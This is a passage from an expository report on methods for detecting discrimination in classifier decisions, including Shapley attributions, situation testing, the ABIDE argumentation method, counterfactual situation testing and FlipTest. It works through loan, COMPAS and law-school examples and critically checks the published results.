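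A column of record numbers would also get −0.37, because no one else has the queried person's record number. An investigator should therefore leave out identifiers and group exact salaries and birth dates into bands.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy by Frye and others, which uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. If race influences where people live and not the reverse, race always comes before postcode. Postcode then gets nothing, and race gets the whole −0.74. But the result then depends on what the investigator believes about causes.

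Causes matter even when no two attributes duplicate each other, because matching can create a misleading association. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. In the paper's equation, 110 grams of carbohydrate without diabetes gives the same expected reading as 10 grams with it. Among people with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective.

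The same error could occur with criminal records if police arrest people from one group more readily for the same conduct. Among people with the same number of arrests, members of that group will then have committed fewer offences on average, so belonging to it can appear to lower the risk of offending. Martin and Haufe remove this error by calculating what would happen if someone *set* the other attributes to given values, instead of selecting people who already have them. In the breakfast example, the share for carbohydrates then disappears. The calculation requires a causal diagram, which generally can't be worked out from a file of past decisions.

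## Comparing outcomes between groups among the neighbours

An investigator who already suspects that one protected attribute led to the refusal can compare how often the classifier refuses similar people inside and outside the protected group, without working out how much every other attribute contributed to the refusal. Investigators used this method, called situation testing, on landlords, employers and nightclubs before computer scientists adapted it to tables of records.

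### Two applicants for one flat

Situation testing was originally an experiment. For example, an investigator sends two testers with similar incomes and references, one Black and one white, to apply for the same flat. If the landlord turns the Black tester away and then offers the flat to the white one, income and references can't explain the difference.

Such evidence is valuable because discrimination often leaves no other trace. Ringelheim (2019) explains in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings* that a landlord who refuses a Black applicant because of his skin colour can easily give an acceptable reason instead, and that the landlord often holds any revealing documents. Under EU law, complainants therefore only have to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the landlord then has to prove that there was none. Some national legal systems accept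 situation tests as evidence, according to the chapter on procedural issues in the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*.

Public bodies run these tests too. Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, summarized a training event where Austria's equality ombud presented tests of rental discrimination and the Czech Public Defender of Rights presented tests of whether people with disabilities could use public buildings. At the same event, Belgium's Unia presented testing as a way to prove discrimination in housing and employment.

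Courts disagree about whether testers can bring a case themselves. The handbook's section on irrelevant circumstances describes a group of Swedish law students who tested nightclubs and restaurants for discrimination. Sweden's Supreme Court let them bring proceedings, but held that their damages could be lower because they hadn't lost anything they wanted. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawyer who had applied for a job only to complain of discrimination couldn't rely on the EU's employment equality rules.

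A single pair of testers is also weak evidence of discrimination, because the decision-maker may just be inconsistent. A landlord who decides every application by tossing a coin will refuse the Black tester and accept the white one in a quarter of pairs. Investigators therefore repeat the test, commonly 30 times according to Alvarez and Ruggieri.

### Ten neighbours from each group

Nobody can send testers to apply for last year's loans, but the bank's file may already contain people who are similar enough. The 2011 algorithm by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini searches for them. Pappadà and Pauli (2022) restate it in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*. For a woman whom the bank refused, it works as follows:

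1. Find the *k* other women in the file who are most similar to her. They are the control group.
2. Find the *k* men who are most similar to her. They are the test group.
3. Calculate the share of each group that the bank refused.
4. Subtract the men's share from the women's.

In symbols, the result is

Δ = *p*_c − *p*_t

where *p*_c is the refusal rate in the control group and *p*_t the rate in the test group. The distance is a mixed one of Gower's type and leaves out sex. If the bank refused 8 of the 10 nearest women and 3 of the 10 nearest men, Δ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

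A positive Δ means the bank refused similar women more often than similar men. Luong and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and treating the woman as a victim of discrimination if Δ reaches τ. Alvarez and Ruggieri normally set τ at 0, so any excess counts as potential discrimination.

Some versions of the measure divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which matters when refusals are rare. Refusal rates of 4% and 1% differ by only 3 percentage points, but the first is four times the second.

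Situation testing takes account of refused neighbours in both groups, unlike the argument graph of Waller and colleagues. The three refused men are evidence that the bank also turns down men like her, and the two accepted women are evidence that being a woman isn't always an obstacle. Searching for men and women separately also guarantees that there are men to compare her with, though they may not be very similar to her.

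### How much of the difference could be chance

With only ten people in each group, a different handful of customers could have produced a different result. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore calculate a lower bound for the difference:

lower bound = Δ − 1.645 × √( [ *p*_c(1 − *p*_c) + *p*_t(1 − *p*_t) ] / *k* )

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how far chance typically moves Δ from the true difference. On a normal curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average, so using 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% interval. The interval has a lower bound but no upper limit because the investigator only wants to know whether the bank treats women worse.

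In the example, the standard error is √((0.16 + 0.21)/10) = 0.192, and the lower bound is 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.192 = 0.18. The lower bound is above 0, so the difference is statistically significant if the investigator sets τ at 0. With τ at 0.2, Δ would still exceed the threshold, but not significantly.

The formula fails when each refusal rate is either 0 or 1. If the bank refused all ten women and none of the ten men, both *p*(1 − *p*) terms are zero, so the standard error is zero and the lower bound is exactly 1. The formula would give the same bound for just one refused woman and one accepted man. Alvarez and Ruggieri's results include a case with refusal rates of 1 and 0 and a two-sided interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

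Such extreme rates are common, because a classifier with a sharp cut-off gives most close neighbours the same decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples as an alternative. A simpler repair is to add one imaginary refusal and one imaginary acceptance to each group and then use the same formula:

| Refused women | Refused men | Δ | Usual lower bound | Lower bound after the repair |
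|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

After the repair, a single pair no longer proves anything, but ten refused women and ten accepted men are still strong evidence. The repair makes little difference when each group has 30 people.

Even a repaired interval assumes that the neighbours are like a random sample of similar people, but the algorithm chose them for being the closest. Testing everyone in a file also produces false alarms. If 1,712 women each get a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 86 will appear to be victims of discrimination even if the bank treats everyone alike.

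### Women just below the cut-off

Errors can also come from sources other than chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated a bank with 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank accepts anyone whose annual salary plus five times their account balance is more than $225,000. Gender isn't part of the formula, so a man and a woman with the same salary and balance always get the same decision.

Ordinary situation testing nevertheless found potential discrimination against some of the women:

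| People in each group (*k*) | Women with Δ above 0 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 44 |
| 30 | 65 | 57 |
| 50 | 84 | 65 |
| 100 | 107 | 85 |
| 250 | 204 | 148 |

Across the 55 cases at *k* = 15, the women in the control groups had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which gives them a score of $224,837, just below the cut-off. The men in the test groups averaged $96,182 and $26,347, for a score of $227,919, just above it. The men's slightly higher salaries and balances were enough to get most of them a loan.

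Men in this file are generally richer, so a woman's nearest male neighbours will often have a little more money than she does, which changes the decision near the cut-off. The interval allows for chance but not for this consistent difference between the groups. A larger *k* reduces the role of chance but brings in men who are less similar, and the number of cases nearly quadruples between *k* = 15 and *k* = 250.

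These cases are false alarms only if the question is whether the bank's formula uses gender. In the simulation, being a woman lowers a person's salary and balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri developed counterfactual situation testing to detect how that disadvantage affects loans.

An investigator who wants to know whether the bank used gender should compare the two groups' salaries and balances before interpreting their refusal rates. Setting a maximum distance between the person and their neighbours would also help, but even a small difference in salary or balance can affect the decision near a cut-off.

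### Correcting the training data

Luong and colleagues also use situation testing to prevent discrimination. A classifier trained on a bank's past decisions will learn any prejudice they contain. The bank can therefore calculate Δ for each woman it refused, change the refusal to an acceptance wherever Δ exceeds τ, and then train the classifier on the corrected decisions.

The woman in the example, with Δ = 0.5, would count as accepted if τ were 0.3 but not if it were 0.6. Pappadà and Pauli explain that the choice of τ is a trade-off between accuracy and the discrimination that remains. A low threshold removes more discrimination but changes more records, so the resulting classifier will agree less often with the bank's original decisions. This lowers its measured accuracy, even though some of those decisions may have been the mistakes that the bank wanted to correct.

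Pappadà and Pauli compared this method with one that doesn't use a distance. Their alternative sorts numbers into bands and compares each person from the protected group with people outside it who match exactly. Exact matches soon run out, so it adds attributes one at a time and, when nobody matches, keeps the result from the last step that had a match. It repeats this with the attributes in different random orders and averages the results.

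They tried both methods on the Adult census file and on two sets of records from New York, one about parole supervision and the other about people in custody. In each case the protected group was everyone who wasn't white. They made versions of the data without discrimination, for example by randomly shuffling race among the people. They also made versions with extra discrimination by changing good outcomes to bad ones for a small share of the protected group, sometimes while doing the opposite for white people.

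In Adult, the exact-matching scores changed visibly between these versions, while the situation-testing scores, with *k* fixed at 32, varied much less. Pappadà and Pauli suggest this is because situation testing always averages over groups of the same size, whereas exact matching can pick up a difference in a very small group. When they used the scores to correct Adult before training a classifier, exact matching also gave better predictions in most of their tests.

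Part of the exact-matching score's greater sensitivity, though, comes from its lack of a control group. The score compares a person's own outcome with the average outcome of the white people who match. Suppose a lender approves 30% of equally qualified applicants at random, whatever their race. A refused Black applicant then scores −0.3, which indicates discrimination by this measure, although the lender also refused 70% of similar white applicants. Situation testing would compare the refusal rates of similar Black and white applicants, both about 70%, and find no difference.

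### A debate about one mixed neighbourhood

ABIDE, the method that Ayoobi and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, compares groups through a debate. It begins with the *K* people nearest to the queried person, whatever group they belong to. The investigator chooses which protected group to test.

The debate has four arguments, each with a starting strength between 0 and 1:

| Argument | Starting strength |
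|---|---|
| People in the protected group do well here | Their acceptance rate in the neighbourhood |
| Everyone else does well here | Their acceptance rate in the neighbourhood |
| The protected group is at a disadvantage here | 0 |
| The protected group has an advantage here | 0 |

Arguments can support each other as well as attack each other. If people in the protected group do well, that attacks the claim that they are at a disadvantage and supports the claim that they have an advantage. If everyone else does well, that supports the claim of disadvantage and attacks the claim of advantage. (One sentence in the longer version, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues' *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection [Technical Report]* (2025), has these relations the wrong way round, but its formal definition has them right.)

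A scoring rule turns these relations into final strengths. Under a rule called DF-QuAD, a claim that starts at 0 ends with the strength

max{ 0, (product of 1 − *a* over its attackers) − (product of 1 − *s* over its supporters) }

where *a* and *s* are the strengths of the attackers and supporters. Suppose a Black applicant has 20 neighbours. The bank accepted 2 of the 10 Black neighbours and 7 of the 10 white ones. The claim of disadvantage has one attacker, with strength 0.2, and one supporter, with strength 0.7. Its final strength is (1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.7) = 0.5, and the claim of advantage ends at 0.

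The two 1s always cancel, so at this stage the strength is the difference between the acceptance rates, or 0 if the protected group does better. As in the earlier example, the bank refused 8 of 10 people in one group and 3 of 10 in the other, so the strength is again 0.5.

The experiments Ayoobi and colleagues report use another rule, the quadratic energy model, though they found that DF-QuAD gave similar results. As printed in their paper, the quadratic energy model turns a difference of *x* into a strength of *x*/(1 + *x*), so 0.5 becomes 0.33. Larger differences still get larger strengths.

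### Challenges about size, selection and diversity

The graph becomes more useful when someone objects to the choice of neighbourhood. ABIDE allows three challenges, and each attacks both the claim of disadvantage and the claim of advantage.

One challenge is that the neighbourhood is too small. The strength of this challenge is (30 − *n*)/30 for a neighbourhood of *n* people, so it is 0.67 with ten people and zero with 30.

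Another is that someone selected the neighbours to get a particular result. To pass, a neighbourhood that contains two people must also contain everyone in the file who lies between them. If it includes otherwise identical applicants aged 30 and 40, for example, it can't leave out one aged 35. Taking everyone within a fixed distance always satisfies this condition.

The remaining challenge is that nearly all the neighbours belong to the same group. ABIDE measures diversity by entropy, which is 1 when half the neighbours belong to the protected group and 0 when all or none of them do. If nine out of ten belong to it, the entropy is 0.47. The challenge has full strength at an entropy of 0 and should weaken as the entropy rises towards a threshold. As written, the paper's formula would never give this challenge any strength because it has a maximum where it needs a minimum, so the program presumably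 does something else.

In the example with 20 neighbours, the two groups are the same size, so only the size challenge applies, with a strength of 0.33. The claim of disadvantage now has two attackers, and its strength falls from 0.5 to (0.8 × 0.67) − 0.3 = 0.23. With the same acceptance rates among 30 or more neighbours, its strength would stay at 0.5.

Under DF-QuAD, a challenge weakens the claim of disadvantage more when the lender accepts fewer people. Suppose there are again 20 neighbours, and white people's acceptance rate is 0.3 higher than Black people's. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.1, the claim falls to (0.9 × 0.67) − 0.6 = 0. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, it falls only to (0.4 × 0.67) − 0.1 = 0.17. An investigator who uses this rule should therefore look at the acceptance rates as well as the final strength.

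### Putting several neighbourhoods together

The number of neighbours can change the result, so ABIDE can also combine several neighbourhoods. It does this by adding an argument that the classifier is biased against the protected group. The argument's strength starts at 0, since nobody should presume bias without evidence. Each neighbourhood where the group is at a disadvantage supports the argument, and each one where the group has an advantage attacks it.

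Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about an African-American person in the COMPAS data. Among the 100 nearest people, 50% of African Americans and 91% of others got the good outcome. The other side of the debate objects that African Americans did better among the ten nearest people, by 74% to 58%. That neighbourhood turns out to be too small and not diverse enough, so the objection fails. (Neither 74% nor 58% is a possible share of ten people or fewer, so the numbers are probably only illustrative.)

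Combining neighbourhoods can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The experiments used the nearest 50, 100 and 200 people, so everyone in the smallest neighbourhood is also in the other two. If the difference is 0.2 in all three, DF-QuAD gives the overall claim of bias a strength of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. This calculation counts the nearest 50 people three times, whereas three independent studies might justify such an increase.

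### ABIDE against the argument graph

Ayoobi and colleagues compared ABIDE with the older method of Waller and colleagues on 1,000 people from each test set. They planted three kinds of bias in classifiers for Adult. The table shows what share of the biased decisions each method found.

| Planted bias | Neighbours | ABIDE | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier refuses all women | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
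| | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The classifier refuses all Black women | 50 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The classifier refuses women in some neighbourhoods | 50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| | 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| | 200 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

ABIDE was also faster than the older method, taking about 4 seconds on the classifier that refuses all women, compared with 28 to 98 seconds.

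The two methods did equally well on that classifier and probably missed the same people, the women whose 50 nearest neighbours were all women. Luong and colleagues' separate search would have found men to compare them with.

ABIDE's perfect results for the local bias mean less than they seem to, because the bias was introduced using the same criterion ABIDE uses to detect it. The altered classifier refuses a woman if the original one accepted a smaller share of women than of men among her neighbours, and the added refusals widened that difference.

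The technical report gives perfect scores for every neighbourhood size from 10 to 200. Some women would probably be at a disadvantage among their nearest 10 people but not among their nearest 200, so the perfect scores suggest that the definition of the planted bias changed with the neighbourhood size. A fairer comparison would plant a local bias without using either method's criterion, for example by refusing women in three randomly chosen occupations.

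### Bias against Black women

The classifier that refuses all Black women is a more convincing test because it isn't defined in terms of neighbourhoods. ABIDE's accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00, while the older method, which reports only single attributes, had an accuracy of 0 at every size.

An accuracy of exactly 0 is strange, since a method that finds no bias should be right about people who didn't experience any. The test probably included only refused Black women, which would make accuracy the share of them that a method found. If so, the result shows that ABIDE can find this bias but is little evidence of how often it gives false alarms. However, ABIDE's precision of 0.92 with ten neighbours doesn't fit this explanation, because there would have been nobody for it to identify wrongly.

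A comparison between groups can detect discrimination against Black women if the investigator defines them as the protected group and compares them with everyone else. Testing race and sex separately may miss it. Suppose a Black woman's ten nearest female neighbours are nine white women and one other Black woman. The lender accepted the white women and refused the Black woman. It also accepted all ten of her nearest male neighbours. The refusal rates are 0.1 for women and 0 for men, and the lower bound for the difference is −0.06, so there is no significant evidence of sex discrimination. But if the investigator compares the ten nearest Black women with the ten nearest people who aren't Black women, the refusal rates are 1 and 0.

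Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish intersectional discrimination, which is against the combination of attributes, from multiple discrimination, which shows up separately for each attribute. They require stronger evidence for each test of multiple discrimination, because running several tests makes a chance finding more likely. With two attributes, each difference must be significant at the 2.5% level instead of the 5% level. The test would not find multiple discrimination against the woman in this example, even though the lender refuses everyone like her.

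But someone has to think of the combination first. Two sexes and the five racial categories in Adult make ten groups to test, and adding three age bands makes 30. Many of these groups will contain few people, and testing all of them will produce more false alarms.

### Results without a right answer

Ayoobi and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the COMPAS and Bank Marketing data and counted how many people each method identified as victims of bias. ABIDE combined neighbourhoods of 50, 100 and 200 people, while the older method used only the 200 nearest.

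| Group | Older method | ABIDE |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | | |
| African-American | 2 | 77 |
| Hispanic | 26 | 13 |
| White | 1 | 1 |
| Asian, Native American or other | 17 | 0 |
| **Bank Marketing** | | |
| Under 25 or over 60 | 20 | 78 |
| Divorced | 19 | 10 |
| Single | 4 | 11 |
| Married | 0 | 4 |

They point out that the 77 African-American cases agree with earlier research on COMPAS. But nobody knows how many of the decisions were biased, so finding 77 cases instead of 2 doesn't prove that ABIDE is more accurate. It may have found real victims whom the older method missed, or it may have raised more false alarms. The comparison is also uneven, because the older method found the smallest share of local bias when it used 200 neighbours.

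The technical report gives a few cases that make the older method's results look doubtful. The older method identified a Hispanic person as a victim of bias even though, among the 200 nearest people, 60% of Hispanics got the good outcome and 34% of the others did. In another case, it identified bias against a woman although the acceptance rates were 84% for women and 83% for men. As in the Adult dataset, it seems to identify racial bias more readily for people in small groups.

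In 2025 Ayoobi and colleagues ran the same comparison on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable ones. They gave it each person's attributes and asked it to predict the outcome. On COMPAS, ABIDE identified 129 African Americans as victims of bias, and the older method identified none. Again, there was no right answer to check these results against, and they describe only how one model behaved at the time.

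ABIDE's own cases need checking too. For one African-American person, the acceptance rates among the 200 nearest people were 47% for African Americans and 85% for everyone else. But the two groups may also have differed in age or criminal record, especially since the neighbourhood was so wide. None of ABIDE's three challenges covers this possibility. An investigator could add a fourth by comparing the ages and previous offences of the two groups. If the African Americans had more previous offences, the investigator would need to compare people with similar records before attributing the gap in acceptance rates to race.

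## Proxy attributes and constructed comparators

The simulated bank in the last section doesn't use an applicant's sex, yet it accepts about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. (Alvarez and Ruggieri report 13.5% and 40%, but these add up to the overall acceptance rate of 53.5%, so they must be shares of all applicants.) The gap exists because the simulation lowers women's salaries by about $15,000 on average and also lowers their account balances, and the bank's formula uses both.

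Salary is therefore a proxy for sex, although it also measures what someone can afford to repay. Comparing a refused woman with men on the same salary hides the effect of her sex, because the bank will usually have refused those men too.

### Changing one attribute or everything it affects

An investigator can test how the bank would have treated a woman if she had been a man by changing her sex and holding everything else fixed. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "all else equal". Ordinary situation testing works this way, and so do experiments that send employers identical CVs under different names. The investigator can instead change both her sex and whatever it has influenced, which they call *mutatis mutandis*, "changing what needs to be changed".

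The more familiar approach is to hold everything else fixed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for whom the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this question rests on a mistake about what race is. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or ID. A clinical trial can isolate the effect of a drug because the patients would be the same people with or without it. The sketch seems to isolate the effect of race in the same way. But most academics say they believe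 race is a social construction, the product of slavery, segregation and much else, which affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others see them. If so, a person of another race would also have had a different life, and the only things anyone can change separately are signs of race, such as skin colour or a name.

Some statisticians reply that changing the race an employer *perceives* is enough. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. Kohler-Hausmann answers that an employer may interpret identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's race. If a Black applicant and a white applicant both list a high-school diploma, the employer may value the diplomas differently because segregation has left large differences in quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods. A researcher could instead give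 the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, but an employer might draw conclusions from that too.

She also thinks a difference in treatment isn't enough to establish discrimination. An employer may dislike freckles, but no law prohibits that. In another of her examples, a man and a woman with the same CV apply for a job in identical skirts. If the employer prefers the woman, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what it is fair to expect men and women to wear to work. Even so, she accepts experiments with matched applicants as evidence of discrimination. She finds them convincing because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment.

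Part of this difficulty disappears when a classifier makes the decision, because an investigator can change only the race on a record. Kohler-Hausmann's argument matters more when such a change doesn't affect the output. Changing the sex on the form would not alter the simulated bank's answer to any applicant, but a refused woman couldn't learn from this how her lower salary affected the decision.

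### Calculating the man she would have been

Counterfactual situation testing, the method of Alvarez and Ruggieri, changes everything that sex affects. It needs a structural causal model, with an equation for each attribute. In the loan example from the start of the report, the figures fit these equations, where *A* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

salary = *U*₁ − 15,796 × *A*

balance = 0.3 × salary − 1,165 × *A* + *U*₂

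The noise terms *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for everything about a person's salary and balance that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The bank has refused a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,948. (The paper also prints her balance as 7,048, but the larger figure fits its equations better.) The method then works as follows:

1. Calculate her noise terms from her actual record. Since 35,000 = *U*₁ − 15,796, *U*₁ is 50,796. Since 7,948 = 10,500 − 1,165 + *U*₂, *U*₂ is −1,387.
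2. Change *A* from 1 to 0 and keep both noise terms.
3. Recalculate the other attributes in causal order. Her salary as a man would be 50,796, and his balance would be 0.3 × 50,796 − 1,387 = 13,852.
4. Find the *k* women nearest to her actual record and the *k* men nearest to the constructed one, and compare the two groups' refusal rates as in ordinary situation testing.

Keeping the noise terms is meant to preserve what is particular to her. She has 1,387 less in her account than the equations predict for a woman on her salary, so the constructed man also has 1,387 less than they predict for a man on his. Alvarez and Ruggieri justify comparing her with the constructed man by arguing that if a woman has to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, comparing her with men on that salary ignores her extra effort.

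The example illustrates the arithmetic, but it wouldn't support a complaint. The bank's formula gives the constructed man a score of 50,796 + 5 × 13,852 = 120,056, far below the cut-off of 225,000, so the bank would refuse him too, and almost certainly the men around him.

A woman with a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 25,000 has a stronger case. The bank refuses her because her score of 210,000 is below the cut-off. The same equations give her a male counterpart with a salary of 100,796 and a balance of 30,904, and his score of 255,316 is well above the cut-off.

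### What the new comparison finds

With 15 people in each group, counterfactual situation testing found potential discrimination against 288 of the 1,712 women in the simulation, and the difference was statistically significant for 272 of them. The 288 cases include all 55 that ordinary situation testing found. For the other 233, the averages show what changed:

| Group | Salary | Balance | Score | Refused |
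|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women nearest to her | 86,332 | 24,734 | 210,003 | 92% |
| Men nearest to her | 85,911 | 24,790 | 209,862 | 99% |
| Men nearest to the constructed man | 96,898 | 28,677 | 240,284 | 5% |

The ordinary method compares these women with men who were just as unlikely to get a loan, while the new method compares them with men who earn about 10,000 more, nearly all of whom got loans.

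Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran both methods in reverse, to look for women whom the bank seemed to favour. The ordinary method found 45, almost as many as the 55 it had found at a disadvantage. If most of these results came from imperfect matches near the cut-off, one would expect the two counts to be close. Counterfactual situation testing found no favoured women, but the simulation almost guarantees this because the constructed man is always richer than the woman.

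The 288 cases aren't independent evidence that the method works on real banks either, because Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the equations that produced the applicants and so already knew how sex affected salary.

### Fair to the individual but still flagged

An investigator who can run the classifier could skip the neighbours and test the constructed man directly. If he gets the same decision as the woman, the classifier is counterfactually fair to her. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this definition in 2017. In symbols, the condition is

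P( *Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X*, *A* ) = P( *Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*′) = *y* | *X*, *A* )

Here *Ŷ* is the decision, *X* is the person's other attributes, and *A* ← *a*′ means setting the protected attribute to the other value and recalculating everything it affects. The probabilities account for uncertainty about the noise terms. When the noise terms are known and the classifier always makes the same decision for the same record, the condition requires only that the two decisions match.

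The simulated bank failed the counterfactual fairness test for 376 women because it refused them but would have accepted their male counterparts. Counterfactual situation testing can disagree with this test because it also looks at the people nearby. Suppose a woman scores 175,000 and her constructed male counterpart scores 220,000. The bank refuses both, so it is counterfactually fair to her. But he is just below the cut-off, and the bank may have accepted 6 of the 15 men nearest to him and none of the 15 women nearest to her. The refusal rates are then 9/15 for the men and 15/15 for the women, a difference of 0.4, with a lower bound of 0.19.

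To compare the two approaches, Alvarez and Ruggieri added the woman and the constructed man to their respective groups. With *k* = 15, this version flagged all 376 women and 44 others to whom the bank was counterfactually fair. They present these 44 cases as discrimination that the simpler test misses. But the bank accepted the constructed man in all 44 cases, and since it was counterfactually fair to the woman, it must have accepted her too, so there is no refusal to explain. The method flagged these women because the bank had refused, on average, about five of the 15 women most like them, which may still be worth knowing about the bank.

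The methods also give different measures of how strong the evidence is. For 135 of the 376 women who failed the simpler test, the difference wasn't statistically significant. In one case the bank accepted the constructed man but refused all 15 of the real men nearest to him, so the refusal rates were 16/16 for the women and 15/16 for the men. Alvarez and Ruggieri want the comparison to represent a pattern because courts often ask for one. But a classifier with a fixed formula always makes the same decision about the constructed man, so the neighbours are more useful for checking how much the result depends on his exact salary and balance, which are estimates.

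### Race and sex in law school admissions

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tried the method on records of 21,790 people from a survey of US law school applicants. The attributes were real but the decisions weren't. They invented an admissions rule based on the typical entry requirements at Yale:

0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × admissions test score > 20.8

The grade average has a larger weight than the test score but much less influence, because it only goes up to 4, while the test score goes up to 48. Raising a grade average from 3 to 4 has the same effect as scoring 1.5 more points on the test. The rule accepts 2.3% of applicants overall, with rates of about 2.6% for white applicants and around 1% for the others.

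The table shows how many people each method flagged with *k* = 15. The last row compares non-white women with everyone else.

| Discrimination by | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| Sex | 77 | 78 | 56 |
| Race and sex, tested separately (multiple) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| The combination (intersectional) | 14 | 130 | 113 |

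The choice of comparator makes a large difference for race but hardly any for sex, presumably because sex has little effect on test scores in the causal model.

The 130 intersectional cases include all 8 multiple ones. Alvarez and Ruggieri take the gap as evidence for a warning from legal scholars, that a law which recognizes only multiple discrimination will miss people who suffer the intersectional kind. They say EU law has this gap. The refusal rates for the other 122 women help to explain it:

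| Test | Women like the applicant's actual record or others in her group | People like her constructed comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Combination | 93% | 1% |

Sex made almost no difference for these women, so they could not show discrimination on both grounds, as required. But most of them could probably have brought a successful complaint about race alone. Alvarez and Ruggieri report that lawyers advise people in this position to focus on the dominant attribute.

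The results are weak evidence of a disadvantage specific to non-white women, because about 92% of the people outside that group are white, which makes the intersectional test close to a test for race. Comparing non-white women separately with white women and with non-white men would better isolate the effect of the combination. If the rule treated non-white women worse than both groups, a complaint about race or sex alone would understate the problem.

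### Equations that the data can't settle

The main objection to constructed comparators is that the result depends on the causal model, and a file of decisions can't show which model is right. The simulated men earn 100,000 on average and the women 85,000. One equation could produce this gap by subtracting 15,000 from what each woman would have earned as a man, and another by subtracting 15%. A woman who earns 35,000 would have earned 50,000 as a man under the first equation, but only 41,176 under the second. The spread of salaries might favour one equation over the other, but the file doesn't record what any woman would have earned as a man, so nobody can check the calculation for a particular person.

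The model may also omit a common cause of two attributes. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that there are no hidden common causes, and they acknowledge that this is difficult to test. For example, if rich parents help people get both better jobs and larger savings, some of the apparent effect of salary on savings is really an effect of family wealth. The model would then overestimate how much the constructed man's higher salary adds to his savings.

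Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that once the people involved agree on a model, whether it is true becomes secondary. They point out that every method based on neighbours has to measure similarity between people, and that how to do this is the subject of a similar unresolved dispute. They suggest that future work could test a complaint under several competing models.

Agreement seems realistic if a regulator consults banks and campaigners before any case arises. It is less likely during a lawsuit, when the bank benefits from a model in which sex has little effect on salary. An investigator can still report how large the effect has to be to change the decision. The woman with a score of 210,000 needs 15,000 more to reach the cut-off, and the equations add 45,316 for her male counterpart. He would therefore get the loan even if the effect were only a little over a third of the estimate. Both sides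 might accept that without agreeing on the exact size of the effect.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagram itself. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. An arrow from sex to salary treats the two as separate things, with sex affecting salary. If lower pay is part of what being a woman means in a particular society, no arrow can represent that relationship correctly.

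Alvarez and Ruggieri respond that a correctly specified model of this kind does change the other attributes when it changes the protected one, an advantage they say critics overlook. This answers the complaint about holding everything else fixed, but not the claim that sex can't be separated from its supposed effects. They credit Kohler-Hausmann with the phrase "fairness given the difference", which they heard her use in a panel discussion, and describe their method as a way to put it into practice. But Kohler-Hausmann rejects the whole counterfactual model of discrimination, so the method is their response to her criticism, not something she proposed.

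### Pairing people without a causal model

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) pairs the members of two groups by optimal transport, without causal equations. This method finds the pairing that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between paired people. Suppose three women earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, three men earn 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, and a lender accepts anyone earning more than 45,000.

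| Woman | Decision | Nearest man | Decision | Man paired by FlipTest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Refused | 40,000 | Refused | 40,000 | Refused |
| 40,000 | Refused | 40,000 | Refused | 50,000 | Accepted |
| 50,000 | Accepted | 50,000 | Accepted | 60,000 | Accepted |

Each man can belong to only one pair. If FlipTest gave two of the women their exact matches, the woman on 30,000 would be left with the man on 60,000. In thousands, the squared gap for that pair is 30² = 900, while three gaps of 10 give a total of only 300 when squared. (Without squaring, both totals would be 30.) FlipTest therefore pairs the lowest-paid woman with the lowest-paid man, and so on upward. The woman on 40,000 now has a counterpart who got the loan.

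The flipset is the set of people whose decision differs from their counterpart's. Black and colleagues divide it into those who did worse than their counterpart and those who did better. With exact pairing and groups of equal size, these two parts are the same size only if the classifier accepts the same number of people from each group. To suggest why the decisions differ, they rank the attributes by how much each differs on average between the people in one part of the flipset and their counterparts, and separately by how consistently it differs in the same direction.

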